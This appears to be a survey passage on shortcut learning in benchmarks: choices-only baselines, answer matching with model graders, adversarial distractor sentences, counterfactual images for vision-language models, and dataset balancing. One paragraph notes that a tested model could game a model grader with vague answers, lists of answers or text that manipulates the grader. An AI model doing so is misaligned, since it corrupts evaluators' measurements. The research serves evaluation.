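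Either way, a model's preference for a position can look like a leak. Without the questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on a set of four-option legal items that Ovcharov tested. But it chose A on 92% of them, and A was correct slightly more often than the other letters, so this habit alone would have earned it 28.7%. To correct for this, Ovcharov put the correct option in each position in turn. Suppose a model picks by position only, choosing the four letters with probabilities $h_A$, $h_B$, $h_C$ and $h_D$. Its accuracy is $h_A$ when the correct option is at A, $h_B$ when it is at B, and so on, and since these probabilities sum to 1, the average is

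$$\frac{h_A + h_B + h_C + h_D}{4} = 0.25.$$

Any average above 25% must therefore come from what the options say.

### What models do with bare options

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested three explanations for the choices-only scores, starting with memorization. They gave the models each question with the correct answer in all four positions, so that only a model that remembered the original letter could choose it. The models beat the baseline only once, and barely. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorized answer letters, but it doesn't rule out a looser memory of the questions.

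They also had the models judge each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options helped. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this comparison did better one option at a time, as one would expect if many wrong endings are implausible by themselves.

Finally, they had the models guess the missing question and then answer their own guess. The researchers read 50 cases from ARC in which LLaMA-2 reached the correct answer this way. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and about 18 of those guesses (42%) meant the same as the original. Guessing the original question therefore explains some of the success but not most of it.

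Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy in 27 of the 36 pairs of model and benchmark when models saw both the question and the options (25 according to the results section), but in only 15 when they saw the options alone. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. When the researchers had GPT-5 Mini reason at greater length, its accuracy from the options alone rose only slightly.

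They then read 180 choices-only reasoning traces from three models and sorted what they found into strategies:

| Strategy | What the trace contains |
| --- | --- |
| Recalling facts | An option is true as a general statement |
| Elimination | An option is false, such as one in which spiders eat grass |
| Patterns | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | A guess at what the item asks, and an answer to it |
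| Shallow cues | 1.5 is the "messiest" number on the list |

Shallow cues were less common in traces that led to correct answers. In those traces, guesses at the question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% in traces that led to wrong answers. Some gap is inevitable, since a model that guesses the right question will usually answer it correctly. The model may also have memorized some of the questions, because the benchmarks have been online for years, although none of the matching guesses repeated a question word for word.

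These findings depend on whether the traces reflect how the models chose, which the researchers checked in three ways. Models gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than expected by chance. GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace over 90% of the time. When the researchers planted an obvious cue, such as a duplicated option, the traces mentioned it. But a model that picked an option for its length and then made up a plausible reason could pass the first two checks, and the third covers only the cues the researchers planted. The researchers treat the traces as tentative evidence, which seems right.

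### Does choices-only success invalidate the score?

Chizhov and colleagues argue that HellaSwag can't be measuring commonsense reasoning if models can find the right ending without the text it is supposed to continue. They found that about 68% of predictions stayed the same when they removed the text, and concluded that the text plays no decisive role in those cases.

That conclusion is too strong, because two sets of mostly correct answers will often coincide anyway. Qwen2.5-32B, scored by which ending it assigned the highest probability, was right on about 84% of the items with the text and 62% without it. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, they would still agree on about 54% of the items, but they agreed on 71%. The errors are stronger evidence of a link. When the model was wrong both times, it picked the same wrong ending about four times in five, while chance would give one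 in three. The endings clearly had a strong influence even when the text was there, but the text also mattered, since the model got 24% of the items right only with the text.

Chandak and colleagues argue more narrowly that picking the correct option is easier than producing an answer, so a multiple-choice score is a poor measure of what people use language models for. They accept that a model given the question may not use the shortcuts. On their entropy item, for example, their trained classifier picked the correct answer, a bare 0, without the question. Gemma 3 27B, given the question and the options, calculated 2.88 J/K and wrongly chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K.

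Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that some choices-only strategies are legitimate. If a model infers from four ingredients that an item is about dough rising, and knows why dough rises, it has some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure. That is a fair reason not to discard the item as meaningless. But a model that relies on guessing the question will fail when the question is unusual, such as which ingredient supplies the gluten, and its score on the original item does not reveal this weakness.

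Asking different questions with the same options can show whether a model is answering from the options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built such a test from 7,611 existing questions in six commonsense and science datasets. They looked for pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each was also a wrong option for the other. The search produced 820 questions. They gave both questions in a pair the same two options, each correct for one of the questions. A model that ignores the question gives the same answer to both and scores exactly 50%. Because each option is the correct answer to one of the questions, neither has the marks of a hastily written wrong option.

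The researchers ranked 12 models by accuracy on the original questions and again on the paired ones. A model that owed its high rank to the options alone should have dropped in the second ranking. The two rankings were nearly the same. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many examples the prompt contained. These values mean that only four or three, respectively, of the 66 pairs of models changed order.

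This is good evidence that none of the 12 models relied on the options alone much more than the others did. It is weaker evidence about the scores themselves, because the ranking would stay the same if every model gained ten points from the options. Comparing accuracy on the original and paired questions doesn't show whether the options raised the scores, since the original questions had up to eight options and the paired ones had two. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and stronger models can score higher when given only the options.

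### Finding and repairing leaky items

The dispute affects which items a dataset's builder should remove. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, describe a tool that tries to remove only the bad ones. It has three checks, each of which uses language models as judges:

- The contamination check searches the web for the item.
- The shortcut check has three strong models answer from the options and then guess the question. It flags an item if they choose correctly but their guess doesn't match the real question.
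- The writing check applies 19 rules from education research, such as keeping wrong options plausible and the grammar of question and options consistent.

For TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, the matching rule makes a large difference. Models could answer 83% of the sampled items from the options alone, but the tool flagged only 6% as having shortcuts.

The true figure is probably higher than 6%. The models choose an option before they guess the question, so a model could pick the long option about yeast for its length, then easily guess "Why does dough rise?", and the match would clear the item. Memory could have the same effect, and the tool's contamination check found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online. Mistakes can also go the other way, since a model that eliminates three options because it knows they are false may still guess the wrong question.

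The judges are also imperfect. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 82% of the shortcut labels, for a Cohen's κ of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The best single judge for the writing rules had a κ of 0.53, and the contamination check had a κ of 0.44. This agreement is good enough to compare datasets, but a person should read an item before deleting it.

Deleting items that a model can answer from the options alone also protects mainly against that model. Ovcharov started with 11,990 four-option items from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each one eight times from the options alone, in random orders. It got 1,419 items right all eight times, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. Ovcharov kept the 8,128 items that Haiku got right no more than four times. Haiku scored 20.4% on these, below chance because he had selected items it tended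 to get wrong. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right without the questions. Of the 18 models he tested on these items, 14 were within about 3 points of chance after the correction for position, so a dataset builder who checked only a few of those 14 would have thought the set was clean.

Rewriting can work better for a single item. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe a question about which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine without seeing the question, because the other three objects belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the bottle.

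But repairs often cause new problems. TruthfulQA's original four-option items let a program score well by picking the odd one out, so its developers released a two-option version. That removed the odd-one-out shortcut, but Chandak and colleagues' classifier still reached 83% on the new version. According to the *BenchMarker* judges, MMLU-Pro has more implausible wrong options than MMLU (17% of items compared with 7%) and more items in which a supposedly wrong option is correct (22% compared with 10%). For example, the correct answer to one question about the change in an atomic number is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 rewrite TruthfulQA items to remove their writing flaws, the rewriting introduced a new flaw in 56% of the items.

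### Taking the options away

Another approach makes the options less informative about any one question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a format in which many questions share one pool of options and the model must match each question to an answer. A long, carefully worded option may still look like a correct answer, but its length doesn't show which question it answers. The tester can also delete some correct answers from the pool and count how often the model answers those questions anyway.

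Chandak and colleagues propose removing the options. In *answer matching*, the model gets only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether this answer means the same as a reference answer. This is usually much easier than determining whether an answer is right.

To measure how well this works, they used Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance. If $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ the agreement expected by chance from how often the two graders say "correct", then

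$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

The correction matters because a grader that approves everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time if 70% of the answers are right. Its $P_e$ is $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, so its π is about −0.18.

They began with MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a program can check answers by fixed rules. The table shows how closely other ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B agreed with that program:

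| Method | Scott's π |
| --- | --- |
| Answer matching, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Answer matching, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

Most of the disagreement for multiple choice (85%) came from problems that the model got right with options and wrong without them.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers set the standard by grading about 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent models used as matchers agreed with the human graders about as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 came close. Judges without a reference answer agreed less with the human graders, and multiple choice agreed less still.

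The researchers kept only questions that make sense without options and have a single correct answer, so this result applies only to questions of that kind. They kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 of the 198 in GPQA-Diamond, and excluded much of the law, history and psychology in the MMLU-Pro set. Even the question about dough is a little too vague, since a grader would have to decide whether "fermentation" matches an answer about yeast and carbon dioxide. Removing the options also leaves any cues in the question, so "2" is as good a guess for a "How many" question when the model has to write out its answer.

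Some models changed rank when Chandak and colleagues switched to answer matching. This doesn't contradict the stable rankings that Balepur and Rudinger found, because their paired questions were still multiple choice. A model may drop under answer matching because it had relied on shortcuts or because it is worse at producing answers than at recognizing them, and the change in rank doesn't show which. The extra grader costs little, and answer matching cost no more overall because models tend to write longer responses when they are given options.

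Using a model as the grader also creates new ways to cheat. The model under test could give a vague answer, list several answers so that one might match, or include text that manipulates the grader. Chandak and colleagues' grading prompt accepts responses that contain more information than the reference, which may let some of these lists pass. They saw no sign that graders favored their own answers, and rankings were stable across three different graders, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to fool the graders. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, since a model that does well only when another model grades it is suspect.

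## Testing whether a model relies on the shortcut

To test whether a model that gets the full input uses a shortcut, a researcher has to change the input so that the shortcut no longer gives the correct answer, for example by replacing a photograph of two dogs with one of three. A partial-input baseline can't show whether the model uses the shortcut.

People must still be able to answer a question correctly after it has been changed to test for a shortcut. Otherwise, the model's "error" may be a reasonable answer to a bad question. The change should also be small, because a model can fail on strange or cluttered input whether or not it relies on the shortcut. Wrong answers that match the shortcut's answer are evidence that the model relies on it, since a model failing for other reasons would give a variety of wrong answers.

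### Adding a misleading sentence to a passage

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD questions after adding one sentence to the end of each passage. This *distractor sentence* resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The result is an *adversarial example*, a question that a person can still answer but that a model gets wrong if it relies on the shortcut of matching words and picking an answer of the right type.

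Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", they work as follows:

1. **Change the question's meaning.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. **Choose a false answer of the same type.** The program sorts answers into 26 types and has one fixed false answer for each. The correct answer here is a proper noun, so the false answer is "Central Park".
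3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. **Have people correct and check it.** Five crowdworkers each fix the grammar, and three others remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer. AddSent then tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer.

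If the program can't change any word, or the crowdworkers reject every version, the passage stays as it was.

Jia and Liang also tested three variants. AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random, without trying them on the model first. AddAny searches for a sequence of ten words that misleads the model and need not be grammatical. It starts with random common words, then goes through the ten positions repeatedly. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever lowers the model's expected F1 score the most. This requires the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers. AddCommon is the same search, but it tries only common words.

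The table shows average F1 scores on 1,000 SQuAD questions. The four models in the second row are among the sixteen in the first.

| | Original | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddCommon | AddAny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Four models | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 46.1 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not tested | not tested |

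People's score of 79.5 on AddSent is misleadingly low. The procedure takes the worst result from up to five versions of each passage, so a careless mistake on any version lowers the score. AddOneSent gives a fairer comparison because it adds one randomly chosen sentence to each passage. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

The errors show that the added sentence misled the models. Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four models had answered exactly right before AddSent and wrong afterwards. The new answer came from the added sentence in 96.6% of these cases, compared with 27.3% for people. The researchers also read 100 of one model's failures and found only one in which the added sentence could pass as an answer to the question.

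Some of the models' successes probably came from the same shortcut. The original passage contained four consecutive words of the question in 41.5% of the cases where the strongest of the four models resisted the added sentence, and in 21.0% of the cases where it failed. A model that only matches words will choose the right sentence whenever that sentence matches the question better than the false one does, so even the score on AddSent may overstate how well a model reads.

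Jia and Liang call this weakness *overstability*, meaning that a model treats two inputs as equivalent although their meanings differ. The better-known adversarial examples for image classifiers exploit the opposite weakness, *oversensitivity*, in which a change to a picture too slight for a person to notice changes the classifier's answer.

AddSent fits the description of overstability well, but AddAny and AddCommon, which ignore grammar, fit it less well. AddCommon's words are not chosen to resemble the question, yet they still lower the models' scores by about 30 points, which looks more like oversensitivity to noise. AddAny's sentences also worked mainly on the model they were made for. The sentences that lowered one model's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61, whereas AddSent's sentences for the same model lowered the others to between 33 and 40. AddSent therefore seems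 to expose a shortcut that the models share, while AddAny mostly finds the weak points of a single model.

All sixteen models predate BERT, so these scores don't show how easily an irrelevant sentence misleads a current language model. The method is still usable, since AddOneSent requires only the model's answers. But SQuAD's passages and answers have been public since 2016, and a newer model may answer correctly despite the added sentence because it has memorized the answer. New passages would make a better test, and the added sentences should also be new, because a model trained on AddSent's output can learn to ignore such sentences.

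### One question, many photographs

With images, the simplest test is to keep the question and change the photograph. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, tested three models this way on 263 questions, such as "How many zebras?", that each appear with at least 25 photographs in the VQA dataset. A model that summarized the whole photograph at once gave the same answer for at least half of the photographs on 56% of the questions. For two models that could focus on parts of the photograph, the figures were 42% and 40%.

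They also gave the models only the beginning of each question. After half of the words, the three models had reached their final answer on 40%, 49% and 45% of the questions. For the question "How many different directions are the benches facing?", one model answered "2" after "How many" and never changed its answer. The most common human answer was "3", but "2" still earned 90% of the credit, presumably because exactly three of the ten people had given it.

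However, repeating an answer isn't always a mistake. People usually asked "What covers the ground?" about photographs with snow on the ground, so a model can answer "snow" every time and be right. The models were more accurate than their overall average on questions where they gave the same answer for just over half of the photographs. A repeated answer shows that a model follows the dataset's answer frequencies, but it can't show that the model ignored the photograph. Testing for that requires photographs for which the usual answer is wrong, and ordinary collections contain few.

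### Images in which the usual number is wrong

Researchers test for the shortcut with *counterfactual images*, such as a dog with five legs. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used them in *Vision Language Models Are Biased* to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. For the animal images, they had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add a leg to each. People reviewed the results and kept 91 animals (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). Image generators also made the logos, while programs drew the flags, boards, illusions and grids.

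Checking these images is essential because image generators have the same biases as the models under test. When Vo and colleagues asked one for an Audi with five rings on its logo, it often drew the usual four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 counterfactual images for counting (36.4%) passed checking, compared with about 90% of those for color or shape. Some images were rejected only because they were ambiguous or of poor quality.

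The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" On unaltered images, all five models identified the subject and gave the right number every time. On the altered ones, their average accuracies were:

| Images | Change | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26 |
| Logos | Different number of stripes, rings or similar parts | 6.13 |
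| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |
| Chess pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25 |
| Optical illusions | Half redrawn to make the well-known answer false | 50.87 |

Vo and colleagues give the average over the seven rows, 17.05%, as the models' counting accuracy. But the illusion questions involve no counting, and guessing gets 50% on them because they are yes/no questions. Without them the average is 11.4%. Across all seven rows, 75.70% of the answers matched the usual number or the well-known answer. Vo and colleagues report similar behavior in GPT-5 and Grok-4.

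They also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on 100% of the original images and 25.11% of the altered ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered images. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100% and 0%. Asking whether the five-legged animal has five legs would show whether the model relies on the usual number of legs or just tends to say "yes".

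Removing the background, or redrawing it for flags and boards, raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to give the usual answer. But the share of usual answers fell by about 41 points while accuracy rose by only 21, so roughly half of the answers that changed became different wrong answers. Without the background, the models were less likely to recall the usual number, but they often still miscounted.

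### CounterCount: small counts and marked regions

Some of these tasks are hard even for a model with no expectations about the answer. Counting the lines on a Go board with 18 or 20 of them takes care, and people with limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on Vo and colleagues' benchmark. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly small counts. Its 554 pairs of images cover 379 subjects, from geckos to the Starbucks logo. Each pair has an ordinary picture and an edited copy with an unusual number of one part, such as a car with six wheels. People verified every pair. In a separate test, 25 people answered each question, and the majority answer was right 98.9% of the time on the ordinary images and 97.5% on the edited ones.

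The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and 14 open models from the Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Qwen3.8, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families. Each question had four options, including both the true and the usual number. The 16 models' average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the edited ones. On the edited images, they chose the usual number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number 11.4% of the time. If their errors had been random, a third would have been the usual number, but 77% were.

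These shares also suggest how much of a good score on ordinary images could come from recall. A model can get an ordinary image right either by counting correctly or by giving the usual number without counting. If the models did each as often on ordinary images as on edited ones, they would score 49.5 + 39.1 = 88.6% on the ordinary ones, close to the 91.6% they got. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. Among the models whose scores the paper details, Gemma-4-31B did best on the edited images, with 64.6%.

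CounterCount has a small artifact of its own, because the rule that generates the four answer options never makes the largest number correct. Models that haven't trained on the dataset are unlikely to have learned this, and average accuracy was almost the same when the researchers removed the options (90.9% and 46.8%). But anyone who trains on these multiple-choice questions should change the rule first.

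The main results are for models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Turning it on for four of the open models raised their accuracy on edited images by 3.8 points on average. Telling all the models that some images had been altered and that they should count only what they saw raised their accuracy on these images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. The same warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting the objects.

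Alzahrani and colleagues also marked the changed parts of each edited image and used these marks in two further experiments. In one, they blurred everything except the part to be counted, so that the subject was harder to recognize. Accuracy rose by 4.3 points and the share of usual answers fell by 4.8 points. In the other, they measured how much attention weight the models gave to the marked region. This weight was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B.

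They then increased this weight artificially in the 14 open models, and accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. That figure is an upper limit because they tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best. For Gemma-4-31B, the best setting gained 0.9 points, or five images. The method can help diagnose the problem but doesn't fix it, because someone must mark the right region in advance.

### Separating expectation from failure to see

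A wrong count can come from a statistical shortcut (answering "2"), from a knowledge-based one (dogs have four legs) or from a failure to see or count the legs. A five-legged dog helps to distinguish these causes, because they lead to different answers:

| Answer | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | The model counted correctly |
| 4 | It recalled how many legs dogs have, or missed a leg |
| 2 | It used a default for counting questions |
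| 3, 6 or more | It miscounted |

A three-legged pigeon is less useful, because "2" is both the usual number of legs for a bird and the default answer to counting questions. Vo and colleagues found that 94.14% of the wrong answers about animals matched the animal's usual number of legs. A general habit of answering "2" can't explain most of these errors, because only a quarter of the animals were birds. Even if every wrong answer about a bird was "2", at least 92% of the wrong answers about mammals must have been "4".

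A researcher can test for such a habit directly by asking about things with no usual number, such as cups on a table, and using equal numbers of images with each count. If the model's wrong answers still cluster on "2", it has a default. To find out whether the default came from a particular training set, the researcher can train two copies of the model on the same kinds of image, one with "2" as the most common answer and one with "3", and see whether the default changes. Test sets with shifted answer frequencies, covered in a later section, rely on a similar comparison.

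It is harder to distinguish recall from a failure to see. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models simply couldn't count, their errors would be spread over many numbers, not concentrated on the usual one. The concentration does show that expectation determines many of the wrong answers. But "4" is also a good guess for a model that can't make out the fifth leg, just as it would be for a person looking at a blurry photograph, so the concentration doesn't show that the model detected the leg and disregarded it.

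Perfect scores on ordinary images don't settle this either, because a model can get the number of lines on a Go board right by knowing the game. The test needs an image that is equally hard to see but gives the model nothing to recall. Vo and colleagues' patterned grids come close. The researchers invented the grids, so the models had no outside knowledge of them, yet the models got only 22.44% of the questions right. In 56.02% of their wrong answers, they gave the number that would have continued the pattern of the surrounding cells. The other errors are probably ordinary failures to find the cell or count its contents. So the low scores on the other images may not be entirely due to world knowledge.

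CounterCount's results also suggest a mixture. Accuracy on edited images fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as one would expect if larger numbers are harder to count. But the models also gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of images with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36% of images with a part added. Poor counting alone doesn't obviously explain why they would do so much worse with three legs than with five, but a model that relies on the usual count of four can easily treat a missing leg as hidden from view.

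There is some direct evidence that the visual information reaches the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the language model, and it got 95.26% of the leg-counting examples right. These encoders must have come from open models, because those of the five main models aren't public. The result shows that the encoders' output contains information about the extra leg, but the language model may still be unable to use it.

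Giving models a closer view of an image can test whether poor visibility is the main cause of their errors. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, added crops, enlargements and outlines of the relevant region to several kinds of counterfactual images, including counting. Crops and enlargements helped the two closed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but barely changed or lowered the scores of several open models. Without this help, GPT-5 correctly answered 78.3% of the questions about ordinary images and 46.7% of those about counterfactual ones. The prompt drew attention to the usual fact before each question, which makes the test harsher than a neutral question would be.

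When Alzahrani and colleagues replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, neither accuracy nor the share of usual answers changed much. The model recognizes the parrot in the image, even if the question doesn't name it, and recalls that parrots have two legs. A blind test with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" would miss this shortcut, because without the image the model wouldn't know which animal the question was about.

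### Looking for the shortcut inside the model

Testing a model on a counterfactual image shows how it responds to that image, but not whether it used the image when it answered an ordinary question correctly. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained *probes* to predict whether an answer relied on the image. Probes are simple classifiers, applied here to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

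Training a probe requires labeled examples, but nobody can directly observe whether an answer relied on the image. The researchers therefore had each model answer every question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the with-image response "mirage-like", meaning that it probably didn't depend on the image. If the model said it couldn't tell when the image was missing, they labeled the with-image response "non-mirage-like". They left out most of the remaining cases as ambiguous.

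The topic or wording of a question could give away its label, so the researchers also reworded each question four times. They looked for questions where one wording led to a mirage-like response and another to a non-mirage-like one, and trained the probes on these pairs. For comparison, they trained a classifier that used only the words of the model's responses. The table shows accuracies in percent for two open models, where guessing gets 50%:

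| Model and benchmark | Probe | Words only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 75.0 | 61.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MMMU-Pro | 65.0 | 57.7 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, MedXpertQA | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, VQA-RAD | 72.0 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, MMMU-Pro | 57.8 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL, MedXpertQA | 57.2 | 45.5 |

The probes did better in every row, so the activations contain some information about the label beyond the choice of words. But several of the gaps are small, and the test sets had at most 100 examples. The researchers also reported the best result from three ways of averaging the activations, which makes the probes look slightly better than they are.

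Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 97.4% accuracy. This is much less impressive, because the label also comes from comparing the model's behavior with and without the image. The activations cover the model's response as well as the question, so the probe could do well just by detecting that the model had declined to answer without the image.

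The label is also only a rough proxy for reliance on the image. If a model is asked "How many legs does this dog have?" about an ordinary photograph of a dog, it will probably answer "4" with or without the photograph, so this procedure could label the response mirage-like even if the model had counted the legs. Conversely, a model that declines to answer without the image may still ignore most of the image when given it. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are heuristic and their evidence is correlational.

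They also propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text, and in the other, it acts as if it had an image that isn't there. They base this hypothesis on differences between benchmarks and haven't tested it by altering the activations. Counterfactual images could provide better labels for such probes. If a model answers "4" for the ordinary dog and "5" for the one edited to have an extra leg, its answer depends on the image. If it answers "4" for both, it either relied on what it knows about dogs or failed to see the extra leg, so a probe trained on these labels would still need a control for visibility.

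## Repairing a dataset by balancing and filtering

If a dataset builder finds that "2" is the correct answer too often, they can balance the answers so that no single answer is a good guess, or filter out questions whose answers a model can predict too easily. Balancing works on patterns the builder already knows about. Filtering can also remove patterns that nobody has identified, but it is more likely to delete good questions.

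### A second photograph for every question

Goyal and colleagues balanced VQA by finding a second photograph for each question, similar to the first but with a different answer. The question "How many children are in the bed?" comes with one photograph where the answer is "2" and another where it is "1". A model that ignores the photographs gives the same answer to both, so it gets at least one wrong.

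To find the second photograph, the researchers used a vision network to pick the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A crowdworker saw these along with the question and the original answer, and picked a photograph for which the question made sense but the answer was different. For example, "What is the woman doing?" makes sense only if the photograph has a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question about the new photograph. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of question and photograph, nearly twice as many as the original dataset.

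For 22% of the questions, workers reported that none of the 24 photographs was suitable. Often the object was so small in the original that similar photographs didn't contain it. In other cases the alternative was too rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. This method therefore tends to leave knowledge-based shortcuts in place. For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as the original answer.

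Goyal and colleagues tested a question-only model and several models that also used the photographs. Among these were HieCoAtt, which can focus on parts of the question and photograph, and MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA competition. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Trained and tested on v1 | Trained on v1, tested on v2 | Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 |
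| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | 48.21 | 41.40 | 41.47 | 43.01 |
| MCB | 60.36 | 54.22 | 56.08 | 59.14 |
| HieCoAtt | 57.09 | 50.31 | 51.88 | 54.57 |

On v2, MCB lost 6.1 points and HieCoAtt lost 6.8. The question-only model also lost 6.8, which suggests that most of the points the other two lost had come from the wording of the questions. Some of their loss may instead be due to the new photographs, which closely resemble the old ones and may be harder to tell apart.

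Half of v2's training set is about as large as all of v1's, so the third column shows the effect of balancing the training data without adding more. MCB recovered 1.9 points and HieCoAtt 1.6, while the question-only model recovered almost nothing. The recovery therefore seems to come from better use of the photographs, but it is small. Most of the further gain in the last column probably comes from having twice as much data.

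The losses were larger on yes/no questions. MCB fell from 81.20% to 70.40% and recovered to 74.89% after training on half of v2. HieCoAtt fell from 79.99% to 67.62% and recovered to 70.93%. HieCoAtt gave the same answer to both photographs in 59.9% of the pairs when trained on v1 and 49.4% when trained on v2. The share of pairs in which it got both right rose only from 13.5% to 17.7%.

### How much of the "2" habit survived

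Pairing evens out the answers to each question, but not necessarily the answers across all questions that begin "How many". When the original answer is "3", the second photograph will often show two of the objects. In the invented counting questions from earlier, the answers 1 to 5 have shares of 23, 39, 20, 13 and 5%. If workers pick among the other answers in proportion to how common they are, pairing every question lowers the share of "2" only from 39% to about 34%.

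Goyal and colleagues plot the new distribution but give no percentage for "2". They report that the answers became more varied, with entropy rising by an average of 56% across question types. "Baseball" is now slightly more common than "tennis" as the answer to "What sport" questions, and together they are less dominant than before.

Scores on v2's "number" questions, most of which involve counting, suggest that much of the skew remained. The question-only model got 31.55% of them right and MCB got 38.28%, so the photograph added less than 7 points. It added 12 points on yes/no questions and 26 on the rest. A model that counts poorly would also gain less from the photograph, so these scores don't measure exactly how much skew was left. *TallyQA* (2018) reports that counting questions make up only about 10% of both versions, so the problem has little effect on overall accuracy.

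### Balancing by discarding questions

When a program generates the questions, the builders of a dataset can produce more than they need and discard some of those with common answers. *GQA* (2019), a dataset of questions about photographs, divided its questions into groups and removed some of the questions with the most common answers in each. This raised the entropy of the answers by 72%. *ReasonVQA* (2025) used a similar method in 20 rounds and discarded 26,100 questions, or 33.4% of the total.

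Both procedures keep the answers in their original order of frequency, so the most common answer is still the best guess, but it is right less often. More thorough balancing discards more questions. In the invented counting questions, reducing the "2"s until they are as common as the "1"s discards 16% of the questions, and "2" is still right for 27% of the rest. Making all five answers equally common discards 75%.

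The builder can also leave the questions alone and change the scoring. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* warns that skewed answers can inflate a score unless the metric compensates. One way to compensate is to compute accuracy separately for each correct answer and average the results. On counting questions with five possible answers, a program that always answers "2" then scores 20%, however common "2" is. But rare answers get as much weight as common ones, so if "5" is rare, the few questions with that answer can change the score a lot.

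### AFLite

AFLite is an adversarial filtering algorithm that deletes whole examples, unlike the version used for HellaSwag, which replaced wrong options. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI and other datasets. With their settings for SNLI, it works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a random tenth of the dataset and set that tenth aside. Use the model to convert each remaining example into a list of numbers.
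2. Split the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels in the other. Do this 64 times with different splits.
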